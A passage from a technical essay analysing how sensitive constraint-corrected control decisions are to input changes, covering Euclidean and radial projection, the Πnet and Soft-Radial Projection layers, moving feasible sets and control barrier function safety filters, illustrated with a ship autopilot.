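The bounded policies earned almost as much reward as ordinary policies in clean conditions and more under attack on every task. They also did better in the worst case than SR²L, a method that penalises the largest change in the proposal near each training state. But on Hopper the bounded policy still lost two thirds of its reward under attack, and results varied widely between episodes. On Walker, the standard deviations under attack were larger than the difference between the bounded and ordinary policies.

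The guarantee doesn't apply to the three robots, so it can't explain these results. Simulators of this kind are deterministic, so two slightly different actions lead to two different states. The theorem measures the difference between the resulting probability distributions by total variation, which is at its maximum whenever the two states differ, however slightly. As a result, no finite L_P exists.

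The CartPole policy is stochastic, and the theorem for stochastic policies doesn't need L_P. Its factor is α = R_max/(1 − γ)². With L = 10 and ε = 0.10, Lε = 1, so the bound on the loss is also R_max/(1 − γ)², while no policy can earn more than R_max/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, the bound is 10,000 and the maximum return is 100. At that noise level, L would have to be below 0.1 for the bound to be less than the maximum return.

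## Projecting a proposal onto a fixed convex set

The bounds so far apply to the policy's proposals. In the ℓ2 norm, the same bounds hold for the governed decisions if the correction step is a Euclidean projection, which picks the closest feasible action, and the feasible set C is convex and does not change with the observation. C must also be closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, because otherwise a proposal may have no closest feasible action.

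### Why projection never enlarges a difference

Let p be the projection of a proposal d. For every action c in C,

(d − p) · (c − p) ≤ 0,

where the dot between the brackets is the inner product. Seen from p, the proposal and any other feasible action therefore lie at least 90 degrees apart. If the angle were smaller, a short step from p towards c would end closer to d. Because C is convex, that step would stay inside C, and p would not be the closest feasible action.

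Now take two proposals, d₁ and d₂, with projections p₁ and p₂. Since p₁ and p₂ are both feasible, each can serve as c in the inequality for the other:

(d₁ − p₁) · (p₂ − p₁) ≤ 0 and (d₂ − p₂) · (p₁ − p₂) ≤ 0.

Adding the two and rearranging gives

‖p₁ − p₂‖² ≤ (d₁ − d₂) · (p₁ − p₂) ≤ ‖d₁ − d₂‖ · ‖p₁ − p₂‖,

where the last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Dividing by ‖p₁ − p₂‖ leaves ‖p₁ − p₂‖ ≤ ‖d₁ − d₂‖, so projection is nonexpansive. (If p₁ and p₂ coincide, there is nothing to prove.)

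For two observations x₁ and x₂, the governed decisions a₁ and a₂ then satisfy

‖a₁ − a₂‖ ≤ ‖π(x₁) − π(x₂)‖ ≤ L_π · ‖x₁ − x₂‖.

The autopilot's bound of 1 degree of rudder for a compass error of 0.5 degrees therefore also holds for the executed angle. A limit that the network's architecture enforces also holds after the projection.

The decisions are often much less sensitive than the bound L_π allows. Suppose a ship has a forward and a sideways thruster, and the rules limit the length of the combined thrust vector to 1. The feasible set is then the unit disc, and projection shortens any longer vector to length 1. The proposals (3, 0) and (3, 0.3) differ by 0.3, but their projections, (1, 0) and about (0.995, 0.100), differ by only about 0.1. The proposals (3, 0) and (4, 0) both become (1, 0). Inside the disc, projection changes nothing. The bound is therefore tight if the policy is steepest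 where its proposals are feasible, but it may be far too high if the policy is steepest where they are not.

### The bounded drift theorem

Miller states this result for CAIS as a "bounded drift theorem". The theorem assumes that the feasible set is non-empty and compact (closed and bounded), that the policy, including any decoding into actions, has a Lipschitz constant L_π, and that the projection is nonexpansive. Miller concludes that a change in the observation changes the governed decision by at most L_π times as much, and that the decision drift is at most the distance from the proposal to the feasible set, which can't exceed the diameter of the action space.

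Convexity is missing from the list, although Miller names it just before the theorem as a condition for nonexpansive projection. It matters far more than compactness. The half-plane of actions with a₁ ≤ 1 is unbounded and so not compact, but projection onto it is nonexpansive because it is closed and convex. A thruster that can run only at full power ahead or astern has the feasible set {−1, 1}, which is compact but not convex. Projection sends the proposals −0.01 and 0.01 to −1 and 1, which increases the difference between them from 0.02 to 2.

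The theorem also assumes that the feasible set stays fixed while the observation changes. This is reasonable when the change comes from a faulty compass, provided the software doesn't use the same compass to calculate the limits. It isn't reasonable when comparing two moments when the ship is in different places, because the limits may have moved too.

A low L_π doesn't make the drift small. Under exact projection, the drift equals the distance from the proposal to the feasible set, which L_π doesn't determine. An autopilot that always proposes 35 degrees of rudder has a Lipschitz constant of 0, but if the rules allow at most 20 degrees, the correction step removes 15 degrees at every time step. The diameter bound is also weak. If the rudder can turn 35 degrees either way, the diameter is 70 degrees, and any rule that returns an available rudder angle, including a gate, keeps the drift within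 70 degrees.

L_π does limit how quickly the correction changes. Writing e = d − a for the correction, the middle part of the proof also implies

‖a₁ − a₂‖² + ‖e₁ − e₂‖² ≤ ‖d₁ − d₂‖².

Two nearly identical observations therefore receive nearly identical corrections. An auditor who finds a 15-degree correction in the log can expect corrections of about that size at neighbouring observations in the same state.

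Miller then bounds how far the correction can move the next state, comparing a single step from the same state. If the dynamics f change by at most L_f per unit of action, a drift of δ moves the next state by at most L_f · δ from where the uncorrected proposal would have taken it. If each degree of rudder changes the next heading by up to 0.1 degrees, the 15-degree correction changes it by up to 1.5 degrees.

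All of this assumes an exact projection, which Miller's solver often failed to compute. If the software returns an action within a distance η of the true projection, two decisions can differ by up to L_π · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ + 2η. The 2η term doesn't shrink as the observations get closer, so a solver with a loose tolerance can add jitter.

### When the norms don't match

Miller claims that projection is nonexpansive under any distance that comes from a norm. This is too broad, because the proof relies on an inner product, which induces the ℓ2 norm but not the ℓ∞ norm. Suppose a rule requires the forward and sideways thrusters to work in a ratio of 2 to 1, so that the feasible set is the line through the origin and (2, 1). The closest point on this line to the proposal (1, 1) in the ℓ∞ norm is (4/3, 2/3), while the proposal (0, 0) is already on the line and doesn't move. The two proposals are a distance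 of 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, but their projections are 4/3 apart.

The same trouble arises if the software projects in one norm and the engineer measures sensitivity in another. Euclidean projection sends (1, 1) to (1.2, 0.6). This reduces the distance from the origin from 1.41 to 1.34 in the ℓ2 norm, as the proof requires, but increases it from 1 to 1.2 in the ℓ∞ norm. A policy with a certified constant of 2 in the ℓ∞ norm could therefore lead to governed decisions with a constant of up to 2.4.

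Euclidean projection onto any closed convex set can enlarge an ℓ∞ difference by a factor of at most (1 + √n)/2, where n is the number of action components. This bound holds because the projection's Jacobian, wherever it exists, is symmetric with eigenvalues between 0 and 1. The bound is about 1.21 for two components and 5.5 for a hundred.

Separate limits on each component don't cause this problem, because projection onto a box clips each coordinate independently and is therefore nonexpansive in both norms. The mismatch matters when a constraint, such as a limit on total power, ties several components together. The simplest remedy is then to measure differences between proposals in the norm that the projection uses. This can be a weighted ℓ2 norm, since that also comes from an inner product. For example, the weights could count 1 degree of rudder as much as 50 kilowatts of thrust.

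### Shrinking a proposal until it fits

Finding the feasible action closest to the proposal can take many iterations when there are many constraints. A faster correction moves the proposal towards a fixed feasible point, the anchor, until it reaches the feasible set. For linear constraints, this takes one division per constraint. The result is always feasible, but the correction can amplify differences between proposals.

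For the box |a₁| ≤ 10, |a₂| ≤ 1 with the origin as the anchor, the proposal (10, 1) is feasible and stays unchanged. The proposal (10, 2) breaks the limit on a₂, so the correction halves both components and returns (5, 1). A change of 1 in the proposal therefore changes the decision by 5. Euclidean projection would have returned (10, 1) for both proposals. Smaller changes are amplified by a larger factor. The proposal (10, 1.1) becomes about (9.09, 1), so a change of 0.1 in the proposal changes the decision by about 0.91.

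*Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (Schneider and Kuhn, 2026) calls this correction hard radial projection. The paper shows that if the anchor is at least a distance m from the boundary, the correction has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + R/m for proposals within a distance R of the anchor. In the example, m is 1 and R is about 10.2, so the bound is 11.2, close to the true constant of √101, or about 10.05. If an autopilot's proposals have a constant of 2, its governed decisions could have a constant of about 20.

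The amplification comes from the shape of the set. For a disc with the anchor at its centre, shrinking and Euclidean projection are the same, and the constant is 1. For a long, thin set, moving the proposal a small step across a long side can move the decision far along that side. A different anchor wouldn't help in the example, because no point of the box is further from the boundary than the origin.

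### Training through the correction

Engineers can apply a correction to a finished policy, or they can make it the network's last layer and train through it. In the second case, the gradient of the loss has to pass back through the correction's Jacobian. For the unit disc and a proposal d of length r > 1, the Jacobian of the projection is

J = (1/r) · (I − ddᵀ/r²).

At d = (3, 0), this matrix multiplies the first component of a change by 0 and the second by 1/3. The first factor is 0 because (3, 0) and (4, 0) lead to the same decision. A matrix that sends some direction to zero lacks full rank, and the gradient in that direction vanishes.

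Suppose the best decision is (0.5, 0) and the loss is the squared distance to it. The network proposes (3, 0), so the ship executes (1, 0). The gradient with respect to the decision is (1, 0), but multiplying it by J gives (0, 0), so this example provides no signal to lower the thrust. Updates from other observations may still move the proposal, because the network uses the same weights for every observation. When several limits apply at once, the gradient can vanish in more directions. A proposal that exceeds both limits of a two-dimensional box gets no gradient.

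The missing gradient does no harm if the best decision lies on the boundary. With a target of (2, 0), the executed decision (1, 0) would already be the best feasible one, so a gradient of zero would be correct.

*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons not to avoid the problem by training without the constraints and adding the projection afterwards. One is that the task may make no sense without its constraints. If the network must choose y between 0 and 1 to minimise x · y, the best choice is 1 for negative x and 0 for positive x. Without the limits on y, the loss has no minimum, and training pushes y towards infinity for negative x and minus infinity for positive x. The policy's Lipschitz constant then grows without bound. Even with the limits, the best decision jumps at x = 0, so a policy with a low Lipschitz constant can only approximate it.

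Projecting the best unconstrained decision onto the permitted set may also give a poor decision. In another of their examples, the loss is lowest at y = x + 2 and the rule is y ≤ x. Projection gives y = x, although the best permitted choice is y = x − 2, in a different valley of the loss.

Another test used a benchmark with 100 decision variables. After about 8 seconds of training each, the network trained with the projection was on average 0.2% worse than a conventional solver, and the network whose outputs were projected only after training was 2.2% worse. With 50 seconds of training, the first network's gap fell to 0.07%, but more training or tuning didn't improve the second.

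### Πnet

Πnet is an output layer that performs Euclidean projection onto convex sets quickly enough for training. It represents the feasible set as the intersection of two sets that are each easy to project onto, typically one defined by equations and one by lower and upper bounds on each variable. A constraint such as l ≤ By ≤ u fits this form if the layer adds an auxiliary variable equal to By and bounds it between l and u.

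The layer then runs the Douglas–Rachford algorithm. Each round projects onto the set of equations, then projects onto the box while pulling the result towards the original proposal. The difference between the two results is used to correct the next round's starting point. The rounds converge to the exact projection. The output always satisfies the equations, but after a finite number of rounds it may slightly violate the other limits.

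Storing every round for the backward pass would take a lot of memory. Grontas and colleagues instead use the fact that another round would leave the final result unchanged. Differentiating that condition gives a system of linear equations for the gradient, which the software solves approximately.

The larger benchmark used to test Πnet has 1,000 variables, 500 equations and 500 inequalities, with a non-convex objective. Πnet solved a batch of 1,024 such problems in 0.28 seconds on a graphics processor, while the conventional solver IPOPT took almost three hours. A single problem took Πnet 6 milliseconds and IPOPT 10 seconds. DC3, an earlier method that reduces violations by gradient steps, took 0.025 seconds for the batch, but its constraint violations were too large for practical use. A general-purpose projection layer took 19 seconds for the batch and about 14 hours to train.

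An exact Πnet layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in the ℓ2 norm, so it preserves the Lipschitz bound of the network before it. Grontas and colleagues state this property but use it only to show that the layer has a derivative almost everywhere. They don't measure how sensitive their trained networks are. In the benchmarks, the network's input also appears in the constraint equations, so the feasible set changes with the input, and the constant of 1 is no longer enough to bound how much the output changes.

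The number of rounds also affects how close the output is to the projection. With the constraints rescaled and the algorithm tuned, 50 rounds were enough on the large benchmark, but 2 rounds on the smaller one did not bring the output close. An engineer who cuts rounds to save time should therefore measure the remaining error η and include it in the bound.

Grontas and colleagues also used Πnet to plan the paths of several vehicles within limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk. They left out collision avoidance, which a ship's autopilot would almost certainly need, because the set of paths that keep two vehicles apart isn't convex.

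### Soft-Radial Projection

Schneider and Kuhn propose a layer that keeps some gradient in every direction. Their Soft-Radial Projection starts from the hard radial projection q(d) and pulls it back towards the anchor d₀:

p(d) = d₀ + r(‖d − d₀‖²) · (q(d) − d₀).

The function r rises from a small positive value towards 1 as the proposal moves away from the anchor, but never reaches 1. With suitable parameters, one of the options given is r(z) = 0.1 + 0.9z/(z + 1). For the unit disc with its anchor at the origin, this maps (3, 0) to (0.91, 0) and (4, 0) to about (0.95, 0).

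Different proposals always lead to different decisions, and Schneider and Kuhn prove that the Jacobian has full rank wherever it exists. In the example with the target (0.5, 0), training now gets a nonzero gradient that reduces the thrust, but this gradient shrinks as proposals move further outside the set. The layer multiplies a change in forward thrust by 0.054 at (3, 0) and by about 0.00007 at (30, 0).

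They compared the layer with others on two tasks, with five training runs each. In the first, a network divides money among 11 assets, with at most 25% in each. The Sharpe ratio is the average return after trading costs divided by the standard deviation of that return, and turnover is the share of the portfolio the network trades at each step. In the second task, a network distributes a ride-sharing fleet over 150 zones, with at most 10% of the vehicles in each. RAYEN is a layer based on hard radial projection, and HardNet uses a formula to correct violations of linear constraints.

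| Layer | Sharpe ratio | Turnover | Time per portfolio decision (ms) | Ride demand served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean projection | 0.44 | 0.16 | 5.81 | 72% |
| DC3 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 8.44 | 84% |
| HardNet | 0.46 | 0.16 | 6.87 | 84% |
| RAYEN | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 84% |
| Soft-Radial Projection | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 84% |

Euclidean projection did poorly on both tasks, which Schneider and Kuhn attribute to the lost gradients. But RAYEN also loses gradient directions outside the feasible set, and it served as much of the ride demand as soft radial projection. This may be because RAYEN loses only the direction along the ray, while Euclidean projection loses one for nearly every zone that it sets to zero or to its maximum. Πnet's good results with Euclidean projection also suggest that the damage depends on the task.

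In the portfolio task, the soft layer pulls every portfolio towards the same anchor, which by itself tends to reduce trading. A network that always held the anchor portfolio would trade only to offset price changes, however sharply its proposals varied with the observation. The low turnover therefore doesn't show that the layer made decisions less sensitive to the observation.

For a governed system, the layer has two drawbacks. Its output never reaches the boundary, so a ship could approach full permitted thrust but never use it. The layer also changes proposals that were already feasible. For example, the function above maps (0.5, 0) to (0.14, 0). This conflicts with the CAIS rule that the system executes a permitted proposal unchanged. Schneider and Kuhn therefore recommend the layer for training a network from the start and advise against adding it to a finished one.

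The layer isn't nonexpansive either. In sets larger than the unit disc, the function above enlarges some differences between feasible proposals by up to 11%. A version of r based on tanh, with the same starting value of 0.1, enlarges them by up to 54%. For proposals outside a thin set, the layer amplifies differences as hard radial projection does. For the box with |a₁| ≤ 10 and |a₂| ≤ 1, moving the proposal from (10, 1) to (10, 2) still changes the decision by about 4.95. Schneider and Kuhn advise placing the anchor well away from the boundary, but the origin is already as far from it as this box allows. To bound changes in the governed decision, an engineer must therefore multiply L_π by the layer's Lipschitz constant for the given set.

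## When the feasible set changes with the state

At sea, the limits change as the ship moves. The rules may permit 20 degrees of rudder at one speed but only 18 at a slightly higher one. An approaching vessel also rules out turns that were safe a minute earlier. So the governed decision can change even when the policy proposes the same action.

Suppose the ship is in state s₁ with proposal d₁, and later in state s₂ with proposal d₂. Let P₁ and P₂ be the Euclidean projections onto the feasible sets C(s₁) and C(s₂), both closed and convex. Adding and subtracting P₁(d₂) gives

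‖a₁ − a₂‖ ≤ ‖P₁(d₁) − P₁(d₂)‖ + ‖P₁(d₂) − P₂(d₂)‖.

The first term on the right compares two proposals under the same limits. Because projection onto a fixed convex set is nonexpansive, this term is at most L_π · ‖x₁ − x₂‖. The second term compares the same proposal under two different sets of limits, so it can be large even if L_π is 0. An autopilot that proposes 21 degrees in both states executes 20 degrees in the first and 18 in the second, and the whole change comes from the second term.

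### Small movements of the set

To bound the second term, an engineer needs a measure of how far the feasible set has moved. The usual choice is the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any action in either set to the nearest action in the other. For rudder ranges from −20 to 20 degrees and from −18 to 18 degrees, it is 2 degrees. When the action is a single number and the feasible set is an interval, a change in the set moves the decision by at most the Hausdorff distance.

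With two action components, the decision can move farther than the feasible set does. Suppose the feasible set is the line segment from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0) and the policy proposes (0, 1). The closest feasible action is (0, 0). If the segment tilts slightly, so that it runs from (0, −0.01) to (0.1, 0.01), the closest feasible action becomes the other end, (0.1, 0.01). The Hausdorff distance between the two segments is 0.01, but the decision moves by about 0.1, ten times as far.

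This happens because the proposal is far from the segment and almost equally far from both ends. The distances are 1 and 1.005 before the tilt, and 1.01 and 0.995 after it. The effect is stronger with a shorter segment. The segments from (0, 0) to (0.01, 0) and from (0, −0.0001) to (0.01, 0.0001) differ by 0.0001, but the decisions differ by 0.01, a hundred times as much. So no fixed multiple of the Hausdorff distance can bound the change in the decision. In both examples, the change is about the square root of the Hausdorff distance.

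A general bound has the same form. If p₁ and p₂ are the projections of a proposal d onto two closed convex sets whose Hausdorff distance is δ, then

‖p₁ − p₂‖² ≤ δ · (‖d − p₁‖ + ‖d − p₂‖).

Jiang and Luo (2026), in *An accelerated multiobjective gradient flow with implicit Hessian-driven damping*, prove this for one family of sets, and their argument works for any two. It starts from the identity

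‖p₁ − p₂‖² = (d − p₁) · (p₂ − p₁) + (d − p₂) · (p₁ − p₂).

If p₂ belonged to the first set, the first product could not be positive, because p₁ is the projection of d onto that set. In general p₂ lies outside the set, but some action in the set is within δ of it, so the first product is at most δ · ‖d − p₁‖. By the same reasoning, the second is at most δ · ‖d − p₂‖. For the longer pair of segments, the bound on the change is 0.141, and the actual change is 0.1005.

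*On Lipschitz Continuity of Projections onto Polyhedral Moving Sets* (Bednarczuk and Rutkowski, 2019) gives the general result as a constant times the square root of δ. It measures δ by the bounded Hausdorff distance, which compares only the parts of the sets inside a large ball. Without that restriction, tilting a half-plane by any angle would count as an infinite movement, because the distance between the old and new edges grows without limit.

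The distances ‖d − p₁‖ and ‖d − p₂‖ are decision drifts. If the proposal lies in one of the two sets, its drift is 0 for that set and at most δ for the other, so the decision moves by at most δ. Only proposals well outside the set can produce the square-root effect. A policy that rarely needs much correction is therefore less sensitive to changes in the limits, whatever its Lipschitz constant.

Suppose the set moves by at most L_C per unit of change in the state, and d₂ is never further than R from either set. The two terms together then give

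‖a₁ − a₂‖ ≤ L_π · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ + √(2R · L_C · ‖s₁ − s₂‖).

For small changes in the state, the square-root term dominates. If the policy observes the state exactly, with L_π = 2 and R = L_C = 1, and the states differ by 0.0001, then the first term is 0.0002 and the square-root term is about 0.014.

### A constant policy with sensitive decisions

The last bound assumes that the set moves at a limited rate. A smooth formula for the constraint doesn't guarantee this. A rudder turns a ship less effectively at low speed, so suppose a rule demands a certain turning effect, s · a ≥ 0.1, where s is the speed and a the rudder angle in suitable units. The policy always proposes 0, so L_π is 0. For positive s, the closest permitted action is

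a = 0.1/s.

The decision is 1 at s = 0.1 and 2 at s = 0.05. The size of its slope, 0.1/s², is 10 at s = 0.1, 40 at s = 0.05 and 1,000 at s = 0.01. The governed decision has no finite Lipschitz constant over all positive speeds, even though the policy's output is constant.

If the rudder can't turn beyond 2, the slope stays at or below 40 wherever the rule can be met. But below a speed of 0.05 the feasible set is empty, so the system has to use its fallback.

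### Control barrier functions

Constraints of this form are common in safety filters, which change a proposed action as little as possible to keep a system in a safe region. Many of them use a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside. For a ship, h could be the distance to an exclusion zone. The theory usually works in continuous time, with dynamics

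ṡ = F(s) + G(s)a,

where ṡ is the rate at which the state changes. The filter requires

∇h(s) · (F(s) + G(s)a) + α(h(s)) ≥ 0.

The first part is the rate at which h changes under action a. The function α is increasing and zero at zero, so the ship may approach the zone, but its maximum closing speed falls as it gets nearer. If α(h) is 0.01h per second, the ship may close in at up to 5 metres per second when it is 500 metres away, and at up to 1 when it is 100 metres away. At the edge, it may not move any closer.

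The filter then looks for the action a that minimises ‖a − d‖² under this condition. Because the objective is quadratic and the condition is linear in a, engineers call this a quadratic program. It is a Euclidean projection onto a half-space that moves with the state, and with a single constraint the answer has a formula. Let b = ∇h(s)G(s), which measures how strongly the action affects h, and let m be the value of the condition's left-hand side when a = d. If m is at least 0, the filter executes the proposal. Otherwise it executes

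a = d + (|m| / ‖b‖²) · bᵀ.

The drift is |m|/‖b‖, so it grows as the action loses its influence on h. In the example with the constant policy, b is s and m is −0.1.

The same thing happens when a vehicle heads almost straight for an obstacle. In Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), *Safety-Critical Control with Guaranteed Lipschitz Continuity via Filtered Control Barrier Functions*, a vehicle moves at constant speed v and can only steer. Its barrier condition involves the second derivative of the squared distance to the obstacle, because steering affects the distance only by changing the heading. When the vehicle is 3 metres from the obstacle's centre and its heading is at an angle θ to the line towards that centre, the coefficient of the steering action is 6v · sin θ. At 2 metres per second, the coefficient is about 3.1 for an angle of 15 degrees and 0.21 for an angle of 1 degree, so making up the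 same shortfall takes about fifteen times as much steering at 1 degree as at 15.

Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, prove that the filter is locally Lipschitz if b is never zero. This means that every state has a neighbourhood in which the filter has a finite Lipschitz constant. Their safety guarantee depends on this property. It promises that the system stays in the safe region under any Lipschitz controller that meets the barrier condition. (Staying safe is not the same as reaching the target, since a filter can also bring the system to rest in the wrong place.)

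However, b must be zero somewhere if the safe region is closed and bounded. As Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortés point out in *Continuity and Boundedness of Minimum-Norm CBF-Safe Controllers*, h then has a maximum inside the region, where its gradient is zero. This is harmless if the condition holds strictly there, because the filter has nothing to correct. Problems can arise only where b is zero and the condition holds with equality. A suitable α can remove such points from the interior, but those on the boundary are the same for every valid α and every barrier function that describes the region.

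One example from the literature is a vehicle whose action is its acceleration. A state is safe if position squared plus velocity squared is at most 1. At position 1 and velocity 0, the vehicle is at rest on the edge of the safe region. If the proposed action is always 0, the filter must apply a braking action of about 1 at some states arbitrarily close to this point and no correction at others, so the decision jumps.

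In a second version, the actuator's effect is proportional to the square of the velocity. On the edge of the region, the filter needs an action of about 100 at a velocity of 0.1 and about 10,000 at 0.01. Since the filter picks the smallest action that meets the condition, any other controller that meets it needs an action at least as large. Smoothing can't solve this problem, so the designer has to choose a different safe region or a stronger actuator.

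### Several constraints at once

A ship may have to avoid two vessels and an exclusion zone while staying within its rudder and thrust limits. The projection then has no simple formula, and its sensitivity depends on how the constraints meet. Mestres, Allibhoy and Cortés (2023), in *Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers*, collect the known results. Three conditions matter most:

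- Strong convexity: the objective rises at least as fast as some parabola in every direction, so there is exactly one best action. The squared distance to a proposal always has this property.
- Strict feasibility, or Slater's condition: some action satisfies every constraint with room to spare.
- Linearly independent active constraints: a constraint is active if it holds with equality at the decision. Each active constraint has a normal, the direction perpendicular to its edge, and no normal may be a combination of the others.

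The table shows what follows for a projection if the constraints are convex in the action and twice continuously differentiable in both the action and the state.

| Additional condition | Governed decision |
|---|---|
| Feasible, but not strictly | May jump or grow without limit |
| Strictly feasible | Continuous and point-Lipschitz, but possibly not locally Lipschitz |
| Strictly feasible, with a single action component and linear constraints | Locally Lipschitz |
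| Linearly independent active constraints | Locally Lipschitz |
| Linearly independent active constraints, all of which hold the decision back | Continuously differentiable |

Point-Lipschitz continuity is weaker than local Lipschitz continuity because it limits how fast a function can change between one chosen state and its neighbours, but not between the neighbours themselves. The function x · sin(1/x), with the value 0 at x = 0, is point-Lipschitz at 0 because its absolute value never exceeds |x|. But it oscillates with ever steeper slopes as x approaches 0, so no single constant covers all pairs of inputs near 0. Mestres and colleagues trace some confusion in the literature to a textbook theorem that describes such solutions as "Lipschitz", where the word means point-Lipschitz.

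These results require smooth formulas, and a ReLU policy has kinks. The engineer can avoid this problem by treating the proposal as a second input to the filter, alongside the state. The squared distance is smooth in both the action and the proposal, so the table applies to the filter. Feeding a Lipschitz policy's output into a locally Lipschitz filter then gives a locally Lipschitz decision.

An example with a single constraint shows why strict feasibility matters. Suppose the policy always proposes 2 and the rule is s · a ≤ 0. When s is negative, the rule permits every a ≥ 0, so the system executes 2. When s is positive, it permits only a ≤ 0, so the system executes 0. At s = 0, every action satisfies the rule but none satisfies it strictly, and the decision jumps from 2 to 0 as s increases past this point.

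A locally Lipschitz decision may have no single Lipschitz constant that holds across all states. The decision 0.1/s is locally Lipschitz at every positive speed s, but its local constants grow without bound as s approaches zero. An engineer who needs one constant has to restrict the states, for example to speeds above 0.05, and bound the sensitivity there.

Linear independence can also be hard to check, because it concerns the constraints that are active at the decision, which the software can identify only after solving the problem. Strict feasibility is easier to check. For linear constraints, Mestres and colleagues describe a linear program that tests it in advance, so a filter could flag a possible jump before calculating the action.

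Bednarczuk and Rutkowski use a weaker condition than linear independence. In every relevant group of active constraints, the number of independent normals must stay the same when the state changes slightly. If the set also doesn't suddenly move away from the chosen action, the projection is locally Lipschitz in both the proposal and the state. The condition on the normals always holds when the edges of the set shift but don't tilt, as with rudder and thrust limits that depend smoothly on speed. The edges set by barrier conditions usually do tilt, because their normals turn as the ship moves around an obstacle.

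### Robinson's counterexample

It is tempting to think that a smooth, strictly feasible problem with a strongly convex objective must have a locally Lipschitz solution. The mathematician S. M. Robinson published a counterexample in 1982, and Mestres and colleagues warn that most problems behind safety filters share its properties. The action has four components and the proposal is always zero. The state has two components, s₁ and s₂, and the constraints are

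a₃ ≥ 1 + a₂,
a₃ ≥ 1 − a₂,
a₃ ≥ 1 + a₁,
a₁ + a₃ + s₁a₄ ≥ 1 + s₂.

The action (0, 0, 2 + |s₂|, 0) satisfies all four with slack in every state. If s₂ is zero or negative, the permitted action closest to zero is (0, 0, 1, 0).

When s₂ rises above zero, this action falls short of the last constraint by s₂. There are two ways to make up the shortfall. Raising a₄ costs almost nothing at first, because a₄ starts at 0 and its square grows slowly, but each unit of a₄ contributes only s₁. Raising a₁ contributes more, but the third constraint then pushes up a₃ as well. Since a₃ is already 1, the squared length grows immediately. For positive s₁, using a₄ alone is cheaper as long as s₂ is at most s₁²/2, and the solution has

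a₄ = s₂/s₁.

The states (0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.005) are 0.005 apart, and a₄ is 0 at the first and 0.05 at the second, so the change in a₄ is 10 times the distance between the states. For (0.01, 0) and (0.01, 0.00005), this ratio is 100. For (s, 0) and (s, s²/2), it is 1/s, which grows without bound as s approaches zero, so no neighbourhood of the origin has a finite Lipschitz constant. The solution is still continuous. At (s, s²/2), a₄ is s/2, about half the distance to the origin, so it shrinks to zero as the state approaches the origin.

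Linear dependence among the constraint normals causes the problem. At the origin, all four constraints are active, and the normals of the first two have the same sum as the normals of the last two. The four normals are independent when s₁ is nonzero, so their rank drops from four to three exactly at s₁ = 0. This violates both the linear independence condition and the weaker condition that Bednarczuk and Rutkowski use.

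Mestres and colleagues also show the effect of this on a system in which s₁ grows at a constant rate of 1/2 and s₂ grows at the rate a₄. From the origin, s₂ can stay at 0 forever or grow as t²/8, and both trajectories satisfy the equations exactly. After 4 seconds, s₂ is either 0 or 2. The filter returns one action in every state, but the model doesn't determine where the system goes. The usual proof that a barrier function keeps a system safe assumes a unique trajectory, so it doesn't cover this case.

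### Projecting onto a ball inside the feasible set

One repair replaces the feasible set with a smaller, simpler set. In *Reformulations of Quadratic Programs for Lipschitz Continuity*, Agrawal, Lee and Panagou (2025) start from a Lipschitz function a_f(s) that returns a feasible action in every state. They scale each linear constraint so that its normal has length 1. The slack in each constraint at a_f(s) then equals the distance from a_f(s) to that constraint's boundary. The smallest of these distances, r(s), is the radius of a ball around a_f(s) that lies inside the feasible set.

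The filter projects the proposal onto this ball. If d differs from a_f, it executes

a = a_f + min(r, ‖d − a_f‖) · (d − a_f)/‖d − a_f‖.

A problem that limits the length of a vector in this way is a second-order cone program. Such problems generally need a solver, but here the formula gives the answer directly. If the scaled constraints and the policy are Lipschitz and a_f is bounded, the governed decision has a Lipschitz constant of at most

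L_π + 2L_f + L_r,

where L_f and L_r are the constants of a_f and r. For a policy that observes the state exactly, with L_π = 2, L_f = 0.5 and L_r = 1, the bound is 4. It doesn't matter whether the active constraints are linearly independent, because a ball has no corners where edges can line up.

Agrawal and colleagues try this on a problem with the proposal (−2, 0) and the constraints a₁ ≤ 1 and a₁ + s · a₂ ≥ 1 + s. For s close to zero, the permitted actions form a thin wedge that opens upwards from its tip at (1, 1) when s is positive and downwards when s is negative. The original quadratic program returns about (0.99, −0.03) at s = −0.01 and (1, 1) at s = 0.01. With a_f(s) = (1 − s², 1 + 2s), the second component of the repaired decision moves only from about 0.98 to 1.02 between the same two states.

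The repair makes the correction larger. At s = −0.01, the drift rises from 2.99 to 3.16. The ball there has a radius of only 0.0001, so the policy has almost no influence on what the system does. In Robinson's problem, Agrawal and colleagues use the action (0, 0, 2 + |s₂|, 0) as the centre. The fourth component, which caused the trouble, then stays at 0 in every state. But at the origin the system executes about (0, 0, 1.29, 0), although (0, 0, 1, 0) is feasible and closer to the proposal.

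The loss is even greater when the feasible set is long and thin. No ball inside the box |a₁| ≤ 10, |a₂| ≤ 1 has a radius above 1. With the ball centred at the origin, the filter turns the permitted proposal (10, 1) into about (0.995, 0.0995), a tenth of the requested thrust. The filter therefore breaks the CAIS rule that a permitted proposal goes through unchanged.

Someone also has to find the function a_f. Agrawal and colleagues suggest two general choices:

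- The analytic centre is the action that maximises the product of the room to spare in all constraints. It requires a bounded, strictly feasible set and smooth constraints, and it makes the decision locally Lipschitz. In Robinson's problem, whose feasible set is unbounded, they first add limits of ±5 on every component.
- The Steiner point averages the set's outermost points over all directions. If a bounded feasible set moves by at most L_C per unit of change in the state, the Steiner point of a set with n action components moves by at most n · L_C.

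Neither choice helps with the rule s · a ≥ 0.1. Scaling its normal to length 1 turns the rule into a ≥ 0.1/s, so every feasible centre must grow at least as fast as 0.1/s as the speed s falls. The ball removes sensitivity caused by corners and tilting edges, but the system must still follow a feasible set that moves away quickly.

Agrawal and colleagues propose using an intersection of larger balls with different centres to give up less of the feasible set. They prove that the resulting solution is unique and always feasible, but only conjecture that it is Lipschitz. They support both methods with mathematics and small worked examples, and test neither on a simulated or real vehicle.

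### Limiting how fast the action changes

Liu and colleagues keep the original safety constraint and limit how quickly the executed action can change. Their filter treats the action a as part of the state and lets it follow a second signal v with a delay:

τ · ȧ = v − a.

Here ȧ is the rate at which the action changes, and a larger τ makes the action respond more slowly. The quadratic program now solves for v instead of a.

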